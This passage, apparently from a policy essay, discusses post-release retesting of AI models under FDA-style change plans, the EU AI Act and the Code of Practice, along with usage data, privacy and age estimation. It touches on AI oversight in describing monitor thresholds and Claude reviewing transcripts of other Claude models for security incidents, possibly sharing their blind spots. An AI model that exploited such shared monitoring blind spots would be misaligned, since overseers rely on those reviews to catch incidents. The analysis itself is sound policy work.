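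At the Mayo Clinic, an algorithm that outlines arteries failed on images from a new type of scanner. A plan for such an algorithm might let the manufacturer retrain it on 500 labelled scans from any new machine, and release the update if it outlines at least 95% of arteries correctly on 300 further scans and does no worse on the old machines. (These numbers are invented.) The regulator judges the test before anyone knows the result, so the manufacturer cannot adjust the pass mark to suit the update.

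The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new assessment.

General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. The FDA can approve a list of changes because the device has a defined purpose and a correct answer to test against. An assistant has neither, and an update meant to improve one kind of conversation can affect any other, so a plan would need a great many tests. If a harmless update had a 2% chance of failing each of 200 independent tests, it would fail at least one 98% of the time. More lenient tests would reduce these false alarms but also let more harmful updates through.

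The idea works better for narrower components around a model, such as a monitor whose threshold the developer resets after each model update. A plan could specify in advance the false alarm and detection rates that the monitor must meet after each reset. The plan would not cover replacing the main model.

Such a plan also covers only changes that the developer makes. For changes in the population, the developer would have to state in advance which shifts would force a retest and which results would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Code already requires the first part, in the form of a list of conditions under which the case for a model would fail. If developers included figures such as the 5.6% above in that list, test results would have stated expiry conditions, and the AI Office could check the figures later.

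### Access to usage data

All triggers based on use require somebody to know how people use the model. The developer usually holds that information but may not have all of it. Once it publishes a model's parameters, other people can run the model on their own computers, and the developer gets no record of their conversations. Contracts with some business customers also prevent it from keeping their data. For such cases the Code suggests indirect sources such as user feedback, public forums and known malware, which may reveal a new kind of misuse but cannot show what share of use it makes up.

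Privacy is the main reason for a developer not to share the data it has. People tell assistants about their illnesses and relationships, and removing their names does not always hide who they are. Monitoring the mix of users requires only a table of weekly shares by language, topic and age group, which contains no conversations. Checking whether the model fails more often is harder because a person or an automated system has to read the replies. Evaluators who work inside the company can do this without the conversations leaving its systems, but users who agreed to let the developer process their conversations may not have expected an outside organisation to read them.

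Users' ages are particularly hard to establish. A developer that relies on the birth dates people enter will miss many children, while one that demands identity documents will collect more sensitive data about everybody. An occasional survey that estimates the share of users who are children, with a margin of error, would often be enough to decide whether to retest.

The time needed to review transcripts depends on how wide the search is. After finding the fourth security incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests, training and other internal work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute per transcript, one person would have needed about 153,000 hours, or some 80 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that it works,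 but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models and might share their blind spots.

A regular retest needs far fewer conversations than that, though detecting rare failures still takes tens of thousands. The larger expense may be the staff and secure systems that outside evaluators require. Critics of Amodei's plan point out that this expense favours big developers. Regulators could keep costs down by requiring a full retest only when the mix of users has changed by more than a stated amount.

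They would then depend on figures the developer produces about itself. A developer that expects a costly retest has a reason to define groups broadly or to call a change immaterial, and outsiders without access to the logs could not tell whether it had done so. Evaluators inside the company could draw their own random sample and recalculate the shares. The Code requires each model report to describe how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it, but does not explicitly require numbers.
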